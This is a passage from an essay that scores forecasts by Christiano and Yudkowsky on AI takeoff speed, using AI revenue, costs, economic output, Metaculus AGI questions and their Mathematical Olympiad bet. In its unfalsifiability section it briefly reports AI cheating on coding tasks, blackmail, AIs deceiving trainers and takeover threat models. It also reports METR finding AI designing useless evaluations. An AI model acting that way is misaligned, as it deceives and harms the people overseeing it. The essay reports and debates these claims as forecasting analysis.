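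As Christiano warned, revenue depends on unimportant accounting questions. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI arrived at $70 billion instead of $50 billion. On a logarithmic scale, adding that $20 billion to the $131 billion raises the ratio only from 3.2 to 3.3, a much smaller effect than the choice of range has.

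The sudden-takeoff view loses the same credit for each new level of revenue whether it takes a month or a decade to reach. The speed of growth does matter for judging whether AI will transform the economy or mature like earlier technologies. You and Bye think each further year of very rapid growth would be evidence for transformation. If revenue tripled every year, the generative AI market would pass $10 trillion in about three and a half years and match today's world economy in about six. They call this kind of extrapolation very naive, and also consider that 2026 may have been a one-time spurt, which began when coding agents became good enough to be widely useful.

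There are already some signs of slower growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, though even the lower rate, sustained for a year, would more than quadruple revenue. OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier. If AI revenue levels off, the gradual-takeoff view will keep the credit it has from this calculation but gain no more.

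### Counting cost instead

Christiano thought cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, especially if large technology companies mostly reinvest what their AI produces. An AI that a company uses only to improve its own products earns no revenue directly, but the company still pays for the computers.

The two measures currently agree for Anthropic, which had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. Its planned spending is much larger. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total doesn't belong in the formula, where it would give a ratio of 5.7, because the payments extend through 2045 and the range is in dollars per year. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of it in the year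 to September 2027. According to NDTV Profit, it expects to incur about $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. That average is about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn, and it gives a ratio of 3.

Adding up capital spending across the industry would give a higher figure, but could easily count the same dollar several times. Anthropic pays for data center capacity, the data center's owner buys chips, and the chipmaker pays its suppliers. If the total without double counting reached $1 trillion a year, the ratio would be 6, or 2.6 bits.

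A supporter of sudden takeoff could reasonably resist this larger update. Capital spending shows what investors expect AI to be worth, and they may be wrong, while revenue at least shows that customers found something worth buying. Using cost makes the measure less sensitive to accounting, but also moves it further from what Christiano wanted to measure, the effect of AI on the world.

### The small effect on output

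That effect is still small when measured by total output. You and Bye put the generative AI market at around a thousandth of the world economy. In the United States, where AI companies are largest, forecasters expect output to grow by 2.6% in 2026 and by 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). These growth rates don't look like the beginning of a takeoff.

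AI may account for about a third of US growth, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). A third of 2.6% growth is almost 0.9 percentage points, a lot for one technology. But building data centers raises output whether or not anyone later becomes more productive by using them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that data center investment has climbed sharply while the effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes.

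Other countries show the difference between building AI and benefiting from it. Canadian purchases of computer equipment rose 28% in the first half of 2026, but about three quarters of the equipment was imported, and imports don't count toward a country's output. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* reports that economists at the Royal Bank of Canada judge the net effect on Canadian output to be neutral. The bank BNP Paribas Fortis expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points to European growth in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe has the potential to capitalise on AI, says BNP*.

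These numbers barely favor either view. Christiano said in advance that both views expect a large effect on output only near takeoff, so a small effect in 2026 has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The output figures do limit what anyone can conclude from revenue, though. Christiano gets credit because AI revenue passed $100 billion without a takeoff, but the part of his forecast that would clearly distinguish gradual from sudden takeoff can't be tested until AI earns between 50 and several hundred times as much as it does now.

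### Alice, Bob and the end of the world

Christiano accepted the objection that no amount of revenue could ever count in favor of a sudden takeoff, but thought this was unavoidable. In his example, Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any time between 0 and 1. As time passes and the world doesn't end, Bob's view becomes less likely.

Bob gave the world a 1 − *t* chance of surviving to time *t*, and Alice gave it a 100% chance. If it survives that long, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − *t*) in Alice's favor. She leads by 2 to 1 halfway through and by 10 to 1 at time 0.9. Bob keeps losing credit for as long as the world survives, but if it ends at time 0.95, Alice is wrong and Bob wins, however far ahead she was.

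A less extreme version is closer to the takeoff debate. Suppose that under the gradual-takeoff view, there is a 5% chance of takeoff between $10 million and $10 trillion in revenue, spread evenly on a log scale. Under the sudden-takeoff view, the chance is 100%, spread the same way. If revenue reaches $100 billion without takeoff, the gradual-takeoff view leads by 2.9 to 1, or about 1.5 bits. If takeoff happens at that point, the sudden-takeoff view gains 5.9 bits and finishes 4.3 bits ahead, because its original probability for takeoff there was 20 times as high.

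Any tally made before takeoff will therefore tend to favor the gradual-takeoff view, even if takeoff is about to be sudden. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should still move toward the gradual one as revenue rises. But a long series of small gains for gradualists should count for no more than its sum. And if Yudkowsky is right that everyone will die after a sudden takeoff, nobody will be alive to credit his forecast with the 5.9 bits it would earn.

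The result also depends on measuring progress toward takeoff in dollars. One reader summarized Christiano's argument as saying that Yudkowsky had thought AGI might have happened by now and Christiano hadn't. Christiano accepted this only if "now" meant the time when AI earns $1 billion a year. If it meant the year 2023, he wasn't sure they had disagreed. He had given transformative AI by 2023 a 5% chance in 2010 and a 2% chance in 2018. If Yudkowsky had given it the same chance, then its absence in 2023 favored neither of them, and the whole update comes from how much AI was earning by then.

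Another participant wondered why Christiano was so frustrated with Yudkowsky over an update of about two bits, since a person who strongly expected sudden takeoff could accept those two bits and still strongly expect it. The arithmetic is correct, because someone who began at 99.9% and applied today's ratio of 3.2 would end up at 99.7%. Christiano replied that in messy subjects a factor of two, or one bit, is about as much evidence as people usually get, and that ten factors of two are enough to bring 99.9% down to 50%. A forecaster who ignores a couple of them every few years will never reach 50%.

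### The charge of unfalsifiability

Christiano complained that supporters of sudden takeoff didn't acknowledge evidence against their view. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, goes further. It criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

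Barnett and colleagues say that predictions about superintelligence are credible only if they follow from a theory with evidence behind it, though that evidence need not include an observed hostile superintelligence. They call a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares reply to evidence of friendly AI behavior by saying that developers trained the AIs to act friendly, so the behavior reveals little about the AIs' motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this reply to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, including that one, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of it.

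Most of the criticism is about what AIs will want, but the critics also attack the book's claim that there will be a sharp line between "before", when AI is too weak to kill us, and "after", when safety methods must work on the first try. That claim is close to the sudden-takeoff view. The critics think AIs will instead pass through a long middle range. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world either. They add that language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because developers released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

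One reply in the discussion was that arguments are evidence too. If there are good reasons to think that a danger appears only in very capable systems, everyone should expect it to be absent from weaker ones. For example, a person may be able to work out how an AI could deceive its trainers even though current models can't carry out the plan. Another reader pointed to human evolution. Early humans were more intelligent than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until a further gain in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* cause havoc across the globe. A steady rise in ability would not have warned the other animals of this.

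These replies show that a theory can be reasonable without making early predictions, but not that it deserves as much confidence as one whose early predictions came true. The reader who defended deductive argument still has to persuade people that each step holds, and without observations to check the steps against, a mistake can go uncorrected for a long time.

The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is also in some tension with the evidence offered against it. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad AI behavior, such as cheating on coding tasks and blackmail, as support for their theory. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behavior is recognizably human and therefore supports the opposite conclusion. They also say the theory would most naturally predict that AIs plot to kill everyone, which AIs rarely do. If these observations count against the theory, it is falsifiable. The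 more defensible complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't said beforehand which behavior would count against their theory, and so can always reinterpret what they see.

The word "unfalsifiable" is too strong, at least for claims about takeoff speed. If world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, the prediction of a sudden takeoff will have failed Christiano's test. But that result may come only when takeoff is already close.

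Two people in the discussion tried to agree on a bet that would get around a similar problem. One expected dramatic AI within about a decade and said money would be useless afterward, so winning an ordinary bet would be worthless. They discussed having the skeptic pay $1,000 immediately and receive $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global stocks, if life was still fairly normal at the end of 2034. Ignoring the risk of default, taking the $1,000 is attractive only to someone who sees at least an even chance that money will have stopped mattering by then. They hadn't settled the details when the exchange ended. Such a bet would test when AI arrives, and a similar one could test how suddenly it arrives, but only if both sides specified how much earlier economic change would count.

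### What silence should cost

Suppose an informed person with no opinion about takeoff would give an event a probability of *b*. A supporter of sudden takeoff whose theory doesn't bear on the event should also give it *b*. If a supporter of gradual takeoff gives it *g* and the event happens, the sudden-takeoff forecast falls behind by log₂(*g*/*b*) bits, which is exactly how much the gradual-takeoff forecast improved on that of the person with no opinion.

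If everyone expected an event, *b* and *g* are both close to 1, and a forecaster who said nothing about it loses no credit. Byrnes thought this was true of AI earning $1 billion. In a related argument, Christiano thought that the rapid growth of revenue and investment, together with the evidence that deep learning can automate real mental work, was almost certain if deep learning was going to be transformative. He gave these observations a generous 25% chance otherwise. Those numbers give a ratio of 4, or two bits. The two men disagree mainly about *b* here, and they could have asked uninvolved forecasters to estimate it before the revenue came in. As of late 2026, it is too late to do this for $100 billion in revenue, but not for $1 trillion.

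Supporters of a theory should lose more credit than this when the theory does restrict the outcome and they won't say where. Someone who tells policymakers to expect no warning before takeoff is relying on earlier AI having limited effects, so they can't also treat every new effect as irrelevant. Scoring supporters against Christiano's range is a fair penalty for declining to name a limit, as long as he presents the range as his own guess and drops it when they supply a better one.

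Conservation of energy is credible even though it doesn't predict half-lives, because physicists have checked its precise predictions in other areas many times. The theory of sudden takeoff has no comparable record, so its supporters need to find other tests that it could fail.

In 2023 Byrnes said, with many caveats, that he expected language models to level off while they still mainly assist smart people rather than replace them. He later wrote that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will. He expects this kind of AI to become superintelligent within two years of becoming clearly relevant to AGI, after no more than about 30 person-years of further research. An AI safety researcher objected that people would build a weaker version first and combine it with language models, so it would join the existing trend.

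These predictions can fail before takeoff. AI agents solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026, which already counts against the idea that language models will mainly assist people, at least in mathematics. If a brain-like AI arrives and then spends five years as a useful product, Byrnes will have been wrong about the most important part of his forecast. Unlike Bob, he can also gain credit early. Byrnes would be much less surprised than Christiano if language models stopped improving while they still needed people to manage any large project, and their revenue leveled off at a few hundred billion dollars.

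## Has takeoff already begun?

Christiano's revenue calculation counts all AI revenue so far as earned before takeoff. Some people think takeoff has already begun, and a few public statements imply that it is already over. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", after the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Elon Musk declared on November 22 that superintelligence had arrived, two days after a researcher at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

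If both men are right, and AGI arrived with Astra's release on September 3, then takeoff from AGI to superintelligence lasted 80 days. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. Counting from their essay, takeoff lasted about three years. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects Musk's claim, and if he is right, takeoff hasn't ended.

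Suppose Ana had given a 70% chance to takeoff lasting less than a year, and Ben had given it 30%. If we use Brockman's start date and Musk's end date, Ana outscores Ben by log₂(0.7/0.3), or about 1.2 bits. If takeoff started in 2023, Ben outscores Ana by the same amount, whether or not takeoff has ended, because more than a year has passed. If it started in September 2026 and is still under way, neither is ahead yet.

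### How uneven ability blurs both dates

One reason for the confusion is that "general" and "intelligent" describe different things. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares mainly about generality will measure takeoff from those early models. Someone who wants human-level ability at everything may not start measuring until takeoff is nearly over, as Baumann warned.

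In the invented example below, every ability takes exactly two years to go from human level to far beyond it.

| Ability | Reaches human level | Goes far beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2025 | 2027 |
| Managing long projects | 2028 | 2030 |
| Physical work | 2031 | 2033 |

If takeoff starts when the first ability reaches human level and ends when the last goes far beyond that level, takeoff lasts eight years. If AGI requires all three abilities at human level but superintelligence requires only one superhuman ability, takeoff ends four years before it starts.

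Musk and LeCun disagree in much the same way. Musk was responding to a result in mathematics. LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). One person replied that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers.

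LeCun's examples matter only if superintelligence includes physical skill, and many definitions cover only intellectual tasks. But Musk's claim is hard to defend even under those definitions. METR found in November that AI designed useless evaluations, and AI that does this is not far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work.

### Useful AI in a little-changed world

People in the 2025 thread about Yudkowsky's village idiot and Einstein also disagreed about whether takeoff had started. One participant thought it had, because fairly general AI systems were already better than most humans in some areas and were speeding up programming and mathematics. The participant said that these systems weren't AGI but could do things most people would once have thought required it, and that earlier models of takeoff were too simple because they didn't account for such uneven ability.

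Another participant thought takeoff had not begun, because world output hadn't doubled in four years or even visibly accelerated. On this view, people had not yet had much chance to observe whether takeoff would be slow. Christiano had expected "merely very powerful" AI to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year some years before AI could raise it to 100%. Growth in 2025 was nowhere near 50%, so the participant argued that if takeoff had already begun, or if very powerful AI was only a few years away, Christiano would call the takeoff fast. The participant thought neither was the case.

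The two participants used different definitions, so both could be right about whether takeoff had begun. The second participant's argument is more useful for scoring, because it shows what a forecast of very powerful AI within a few years implies about Christiano's test. The table gives the growth that would still make takeoff count as slow by that test, assuming the world economy grew by 3% a year from 2024 through 2026.

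| First year in which world output doubles | Growth needed beforehand for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 83% in 2027 |
| 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 through 2029 |
| 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 through 2030 |

Anyone who expects output to double during 2029 must expect either that extraordinary growth will begin almost immediately or that takeoff will be fast in Christiano's sense. If growth is ordinary in 2027, a slow takeoff with a doubling in 2029 would require growth of about 83% in 2028.

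However, very powerful AI might come soon without doubling the economy in a year. Forecasters on Metaculus put the median date for the first "general AI" at November 2030, but a smaller group of 35 expects world output to be growing by only about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. At that rate, output takes almost ten years to double. If both forecasts are right, AGI will arrive soon but the economy will show no takeoff for at least several years.

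### Has AGI arrived?

The most careful argument that takeoff has begun is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). They argue that it is unfair to demand perfection or competence in every field from a machine, since people count as generally intelligent without either. They also think a machine doesn't need a body or a humanlike way of thinking to count as generally intelligent.

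The four researchers propose three tiers of evidence for general intelligence, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve and the researchers don't require. They concluded in February that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. Since then, AI has made mathematical discoveries that belong in the third.

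*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* paper slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters for scoring because a language model may be generally intelligent by the standards people apply to one another, while a forecaster who wrote "AGI" ten years ago may have meant a machine that could take over most professional jobs. The *Nature* argument gives good reason to accept that language models are generally intelligent in the first sense, but it doesn't establish that they could take over most professional jobs.

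People who have long worked on AGI don't agree either. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the physicist who coined the term had said by April 2026 that AGI was already here. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, told Musser in September that it wasn't. Goertzel finds that Astra gets things done faster but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first complaint is more relevant to superintelligence, since AGI only needs to match people. A lack of creativity is a better reason not to call Astra AGI, but it is harder to measure.

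Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than today's models and to learn better from much less text. This standard concerns how an AI gets its abilities rather than what it can do, so an AI could fail it and still transform the economy.

The psychologist Gary Marcus raises a more practical objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He says that success on the ARC-AGI tests isn't proof of AGI, and he expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Astra's scores are uneven. AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

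There is no generally accepted test of AGI, and Brockman didn't name one. He also dated it loosely, suggesting that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, by contrast, have proposed ten tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. People can still argue about the choice of tasks, but that is easier to settle than whether AI is "there".

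### Watering down AGI makes takeoff look slower

Many people now expect AGI within a few years, but some use the term for something fairly modest. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra says that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to have a milder version in mind. Because they start counting from that milder version, their expected takeoff seems longer than it would if they started from a more demanding one.

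Suppose a forecaster expects a capable but unreliable general assistant in 2027, AI that can do all intellectual work in 2031, and radical superintelligence in 2033. Measured from AGI to superintelligence, takeoff lasts six years if AGI means the assistant and two years if it means AI that can do all intellectual work. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events on the same dates but seem to disagree about takeoff speed by a factor of three because they define AGI differently.

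So it is safer to compare their dates for each event than their figures for the length of takeoff. Cotra finds "superintelligence" just as hard to define, because one can't easily say how "super" an AI must be without naming things it should be able to do in the real world.

### A question that waits for a video game

Metaculus shows what happens when someone does try to pin down the start. Its question about the first "weakly general AI" has four conditions, which a single system must meet. They are given in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question. The system must:

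- reliably pass a Turing test, a text conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big";
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
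- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress during the game. This requirement excludes a chatbot attached to a separate game-playing program. The question closes if someone demonstrates such a system or its developers confidently and credibly state that it meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote.

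In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

A strict judge might not accept this tally, since it combines three models and the question requires one. Newer models could surely do at least as well on all three tests, but the Turing test and SAT conditions raise other problems. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did actual humans. But *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who knows how chatbots behave could ask for instructions to make a chemical weapon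 and recognize the AI by its refusal. An AI that imitates people well might then fail because its developers made it cautious. The SAT condition is hard to check because developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to count the exams in it.

The question was still open in October 2026. The median forecast on Metaculus was September 3, 2027, with half the probability between September 23, 2026 and November 1, 2029.

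The median forecast has not moved much in two years. It was around the beginning of October 2027 in late 2024 and September 27, 2027 in October 2025. By June 2026 it had slipped to June 2028, according to Metaculus, before returning to September 2027. A stable forecast isn't necessarily a bad one, but the median moved nine months later between October 2025 and June 2026, even though time horizons grew faster than even Cotra had expected and AI started to solve famous mathematical problems. Forecasters seem to be predicting when someone will complete the formalities for resolving the question rather than when AI will become weakly general.

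The reason is that a question with several required conditions closes only when the slowest of them is met. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which AI meets the four conditions, then

closing date ≥ max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

If a question requires one system to meet all four conditions, it may close later than the date by which each has been met, because different systems may have met them. If three conditions are certain to be met by the end of a year and the fourth has a 30% chance, the question has at most a 30% chance of closing by then. Progress elsewhere in AI raises this limit only if it makes the fourth condition more likely.

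Someone must also run the test, and developers have little commercial reason to show that their latest model can learn an Atari game from the 1980s. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the question resolved in spirit since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57, a system that plays Atari games, both showed considerable generality. The lack of incentive to run the Atari test is a fair complaint, but 2020 seems too early, because by Mollick's count AI met the SAT and Turing test conditions only with later models.

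People who read the conditions closely had an advantage. The median forecast on Metaculus's weak AGI question was once October 18, 2025. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market based on that question, one trader bet against it because of the conditions involving Montezuma's Revenge and a unified system. The Metaculus question stayed open past the end of 2025. The trader could have been right about the question while thinking that AI was already quite general.

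The Atari condition measures an important ability, learning a game from scratch, which Epoch AI considers a reasonable proxy for learning a new job. An AI that could learn new jobs would be much more capable than one that only uses what it learned in training. But Epoch prefers obscure games that AI is unlikely to have encountered before, and Montezuma's Revenge is famous. A model trained on a walkthrough could explore all 24 rooms without showing much ability to learn.

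Other games suggest that this ability was weak until recently. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, the first model in its line to do so, and took about 112,000 steps. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, according to AGI Society. The condition may therefore have kept the question open for a good reason until 2026, but since then mostly because nobody has demonstrated that a system meets it.

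A question can also close too early. All the tasks in the weak AGI question are short, so an AI could pass them and still be unable to manage a month-long project. Some people have the same worry about Metaculus's stronger question on "general AI", which also requires a complex manual task. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76%.

### From weak AGI to superintelligence

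Two other Metaculus questions measure time from the creation of weak AGI. Barnett asks in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* when a superintelligent "oracle" will follow. The Metaculus user casens (2021) asks the same about "superintelligent AI" in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. The table gives the forecasts in months.

| | Superintelligent oracle | Superintelligent AI | Difference |
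|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, late 2024 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| Median, late 2024 | 19.7 | 42.2 | 22.5 |
| Upper quartile, late 2024 | 119 | 142 | 23 |
| Median, October 2025 | 22.4 | 32.6 | 10.2 |

If the same people had answered both questions on the same day, the whole difference would come from the end point. A difference in this direction makes sense, because an oracle, as AI researchers usually use the word, only answers questions. The tags on the question by casens include the Nobel Prize and RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, which suggests a higher standard that might involve scientific or physical achievements. An AI that meets that standard should also be able to answer questions, so it shouldn't arrive before the oracle.

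But different groups answered the two questions, and the gap fell by more than half in a year although the end points presumably stayed the same. From late 2024 to October 2025, the oracle question went from 231 forecasters to only 240, while the other went from 283 to 332, so the oracle median may consist largely of old forecasts. If the effect of the end point was constant, it explains at most about 10 of the original 22.5 months, and the rest came from who answered and when. But the effect might have changed, for example if forecasters became more optimistic about robots and so expected a physical requirement to add less delay.

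The questions also have different upper limits, 360 months for the oracle and 600 for superintelligent AI. This probably has little effect on the medians, since only 16% and 11% of the probability, respectively, lay beyond them.

By October 2026 the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI had fallen to 28.1 months. Adding this to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general AI" on Metaculus's stronger question. The medians come from different groups and can't strictly be added, but taken at face value they imply that superintelligence will arrive before general AI, as in the invented example where takeoff ended before it started.

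The late start of weak AGI could distort both durations. Suppose developers build a superintelligent oracle in early 2027, but nobody shows a general AI learning Montezuma's Revenge until that September. The oracle would precede weak AGI by several months. The lowest value on Barnett's scale is 0.033 months, or about a day, and forecasters gave a 3.9% chance to anything shorter. A judge who placed the result below that minimum would record a takeoff of less than a day, which is fast by Bostrom's definition, even if AI had improved gradually.

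## How was the Mathematical Olympiad bet settled, and what was it worth?

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which high-school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. In 2021 and 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal there by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Their terms were at first about as unclear as those of the Metaculus questions on AGI, but this question closed, and Christiano confirmed the result, which went against him.

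### Looking for a disagreement

Christiano had offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and asked Yudkowsky to pick one. He often saw events that seemed to support his view and wanted predictions on record to guard against hindsight.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because both forecast the near future by extending current trends. In one of their 2021 conversations, they and Cotra discussed choosing a set of AI performance measures and betting on how many would break from their trends. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because, he said, if he pointed to a trend that suited his view, Christiano would bet on it too, leaving Yudkowsky to protest that the trend was his.

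They came closer when they discussed inventions. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea did more good than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer was such an idea. Christiano estimated from the original paper's translation results that the transformer was worth about 100 times as much computing for English to German and 10 times for English to French. He counted this as evidence against his view but still expected such large gains to become rarer as the field grew. To bet on this, they would have had to agree on which fields were crowded enough to count and how to compare training costs that companies might never publish.

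Yudkowsky also named events that would make the world look more like Christiano's forecast, including a $10 trillion training run and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. But Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he expected the training run only after people had confronted the risk from AI. Christiano writes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they also looked for claims Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

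The Olympiad came up because Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI that proves theorems. Christiano replied that a gold medal was significantly more than five years away, and gave it about a 1% chance by 2024. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it about 8% by 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled that to about 16%.

Christiano then looked at some recent contests and found that solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He raised his forecast from under 4% to 8%. He kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the contest's hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no number.

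### Which AI, which contest and by when

Both forecasts referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Its rules required developers to release the AI openly before the contest began. Yudkowsky wanted to forecast what AI could do, not whether a company would release it openly. Christiano didn't care about the release either, so they ignored that condition.

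The deadline caused more trouble because Yudkowsky had forecast that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's summary required an AI built before the contest. An AI finished in October 2025 could meet the first condition but not the second. Yudkowsky had also suggested testing the AI on past Olympiad problems that it had not trained on, but Christiano's post left out that part of Yudkowsky's sentence.

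In early 2025, traders in a Manifold market on the bet argued about whether one of OpenAI's new models could win it by solving the 2024 problems. One trader thought that should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. Others pointed to the words "before the IMO", and one warned that a later model might have the answers in its training data. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count.

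Christiano gave fuller rules in a comment on the market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede if a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. He added several conditions:

- By that date the developers must have written the software, built the computers and chosen which version to enter. They could not run a hundred systems and report whichever one won.
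- The AI had four and a half hours for each day's problems. It could draft many proofs but had to choose one to submit.
- Incomplete solutions earned nothing.
- A company could grade its own AI, as long as its grading looked defensible.

Christiano said that letting an AI attempt any past contest was "obviously" not what they had in mind. Christiano clearly didn't mean that, but Yudkowsky's remark about past problems comes close to it. Christiano was more flexible about an AI attempting the 2025 problems later that year. He would have given that version a 10% chance, and he wouldn't have thought it crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on it.

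These details change the score. A gold medal favors Yudkowsky, who forecast 16%, by 0.68 bits if Christiano's forecast was 10%, by 1 bit if it was 8%, and by 2 bits if it was the 4% Christiano gave before he looked at the problems.

The market had a simpler rule and would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders therefore didn't need the two to agree on the wording. But Yudkowsky could have closed the market by declaring himself the winner, even if Christiano disagreed. One trader worried that one of them would say he had been right in spirit but had lost the bet under its exact wording.

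### The 2025 contest

In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, though it took longer than students are allowed. Christiano had said in 2022 that Yudkowsky would get no credit for a silver, so this result did not settle the bet.

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's Olympiad. Its score of 35 points was the minimum for a gold medal. The model worked within the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access, and three former Olympiad medalists graded each proof for OpenAI. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also scored 35, and the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its solutions.

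The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on the format. Students' results would look much better if their team leader gave them several days, let them work together, submitted only their best solutions, or quietly withdrew them when they did badly. Christiano's rules had already covered most of this. They fixed the time limit and let the AI choose among its own drafts. They also allowed any number of companies to try, so unreported failures didn't affect the bet.

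Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved "yes". Traders in another market on whether an AI would win gold in 2025 expected it to resolve "no". In the latest trades listed on Struct's *ai wins math olympiad in 2025*, a "yes" share cost 0.1 cents. That market relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate AI mathematics prize to show that an AI had won.

Neither company's AI solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. His 4% forecast for that problem did well, but it earned him no credit over Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had given no number. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

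In 2022 a commenter who had served on the jury of another mathematics competition warned that winning gold could be much easier than solving the hardest problem. The commenter estimated that a specialized program might have scored 35 points in the 2015 contest while being far from able to solve the sixth problem. In 2025 AI scored exactly 35 points, also without solving the sixth problem. The 2025 contest was also favorable because its third problem was unusually easy.

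Christiano had worried that AI might win gold in a lucky year, but he had mainly pictured a more traditional theorem prover doing it when four problems were enough. General-purpose language models instead solved five, so he was more wrong about how AI would win gold than the bet's result alone shows.

### One bit for Yudkowsky

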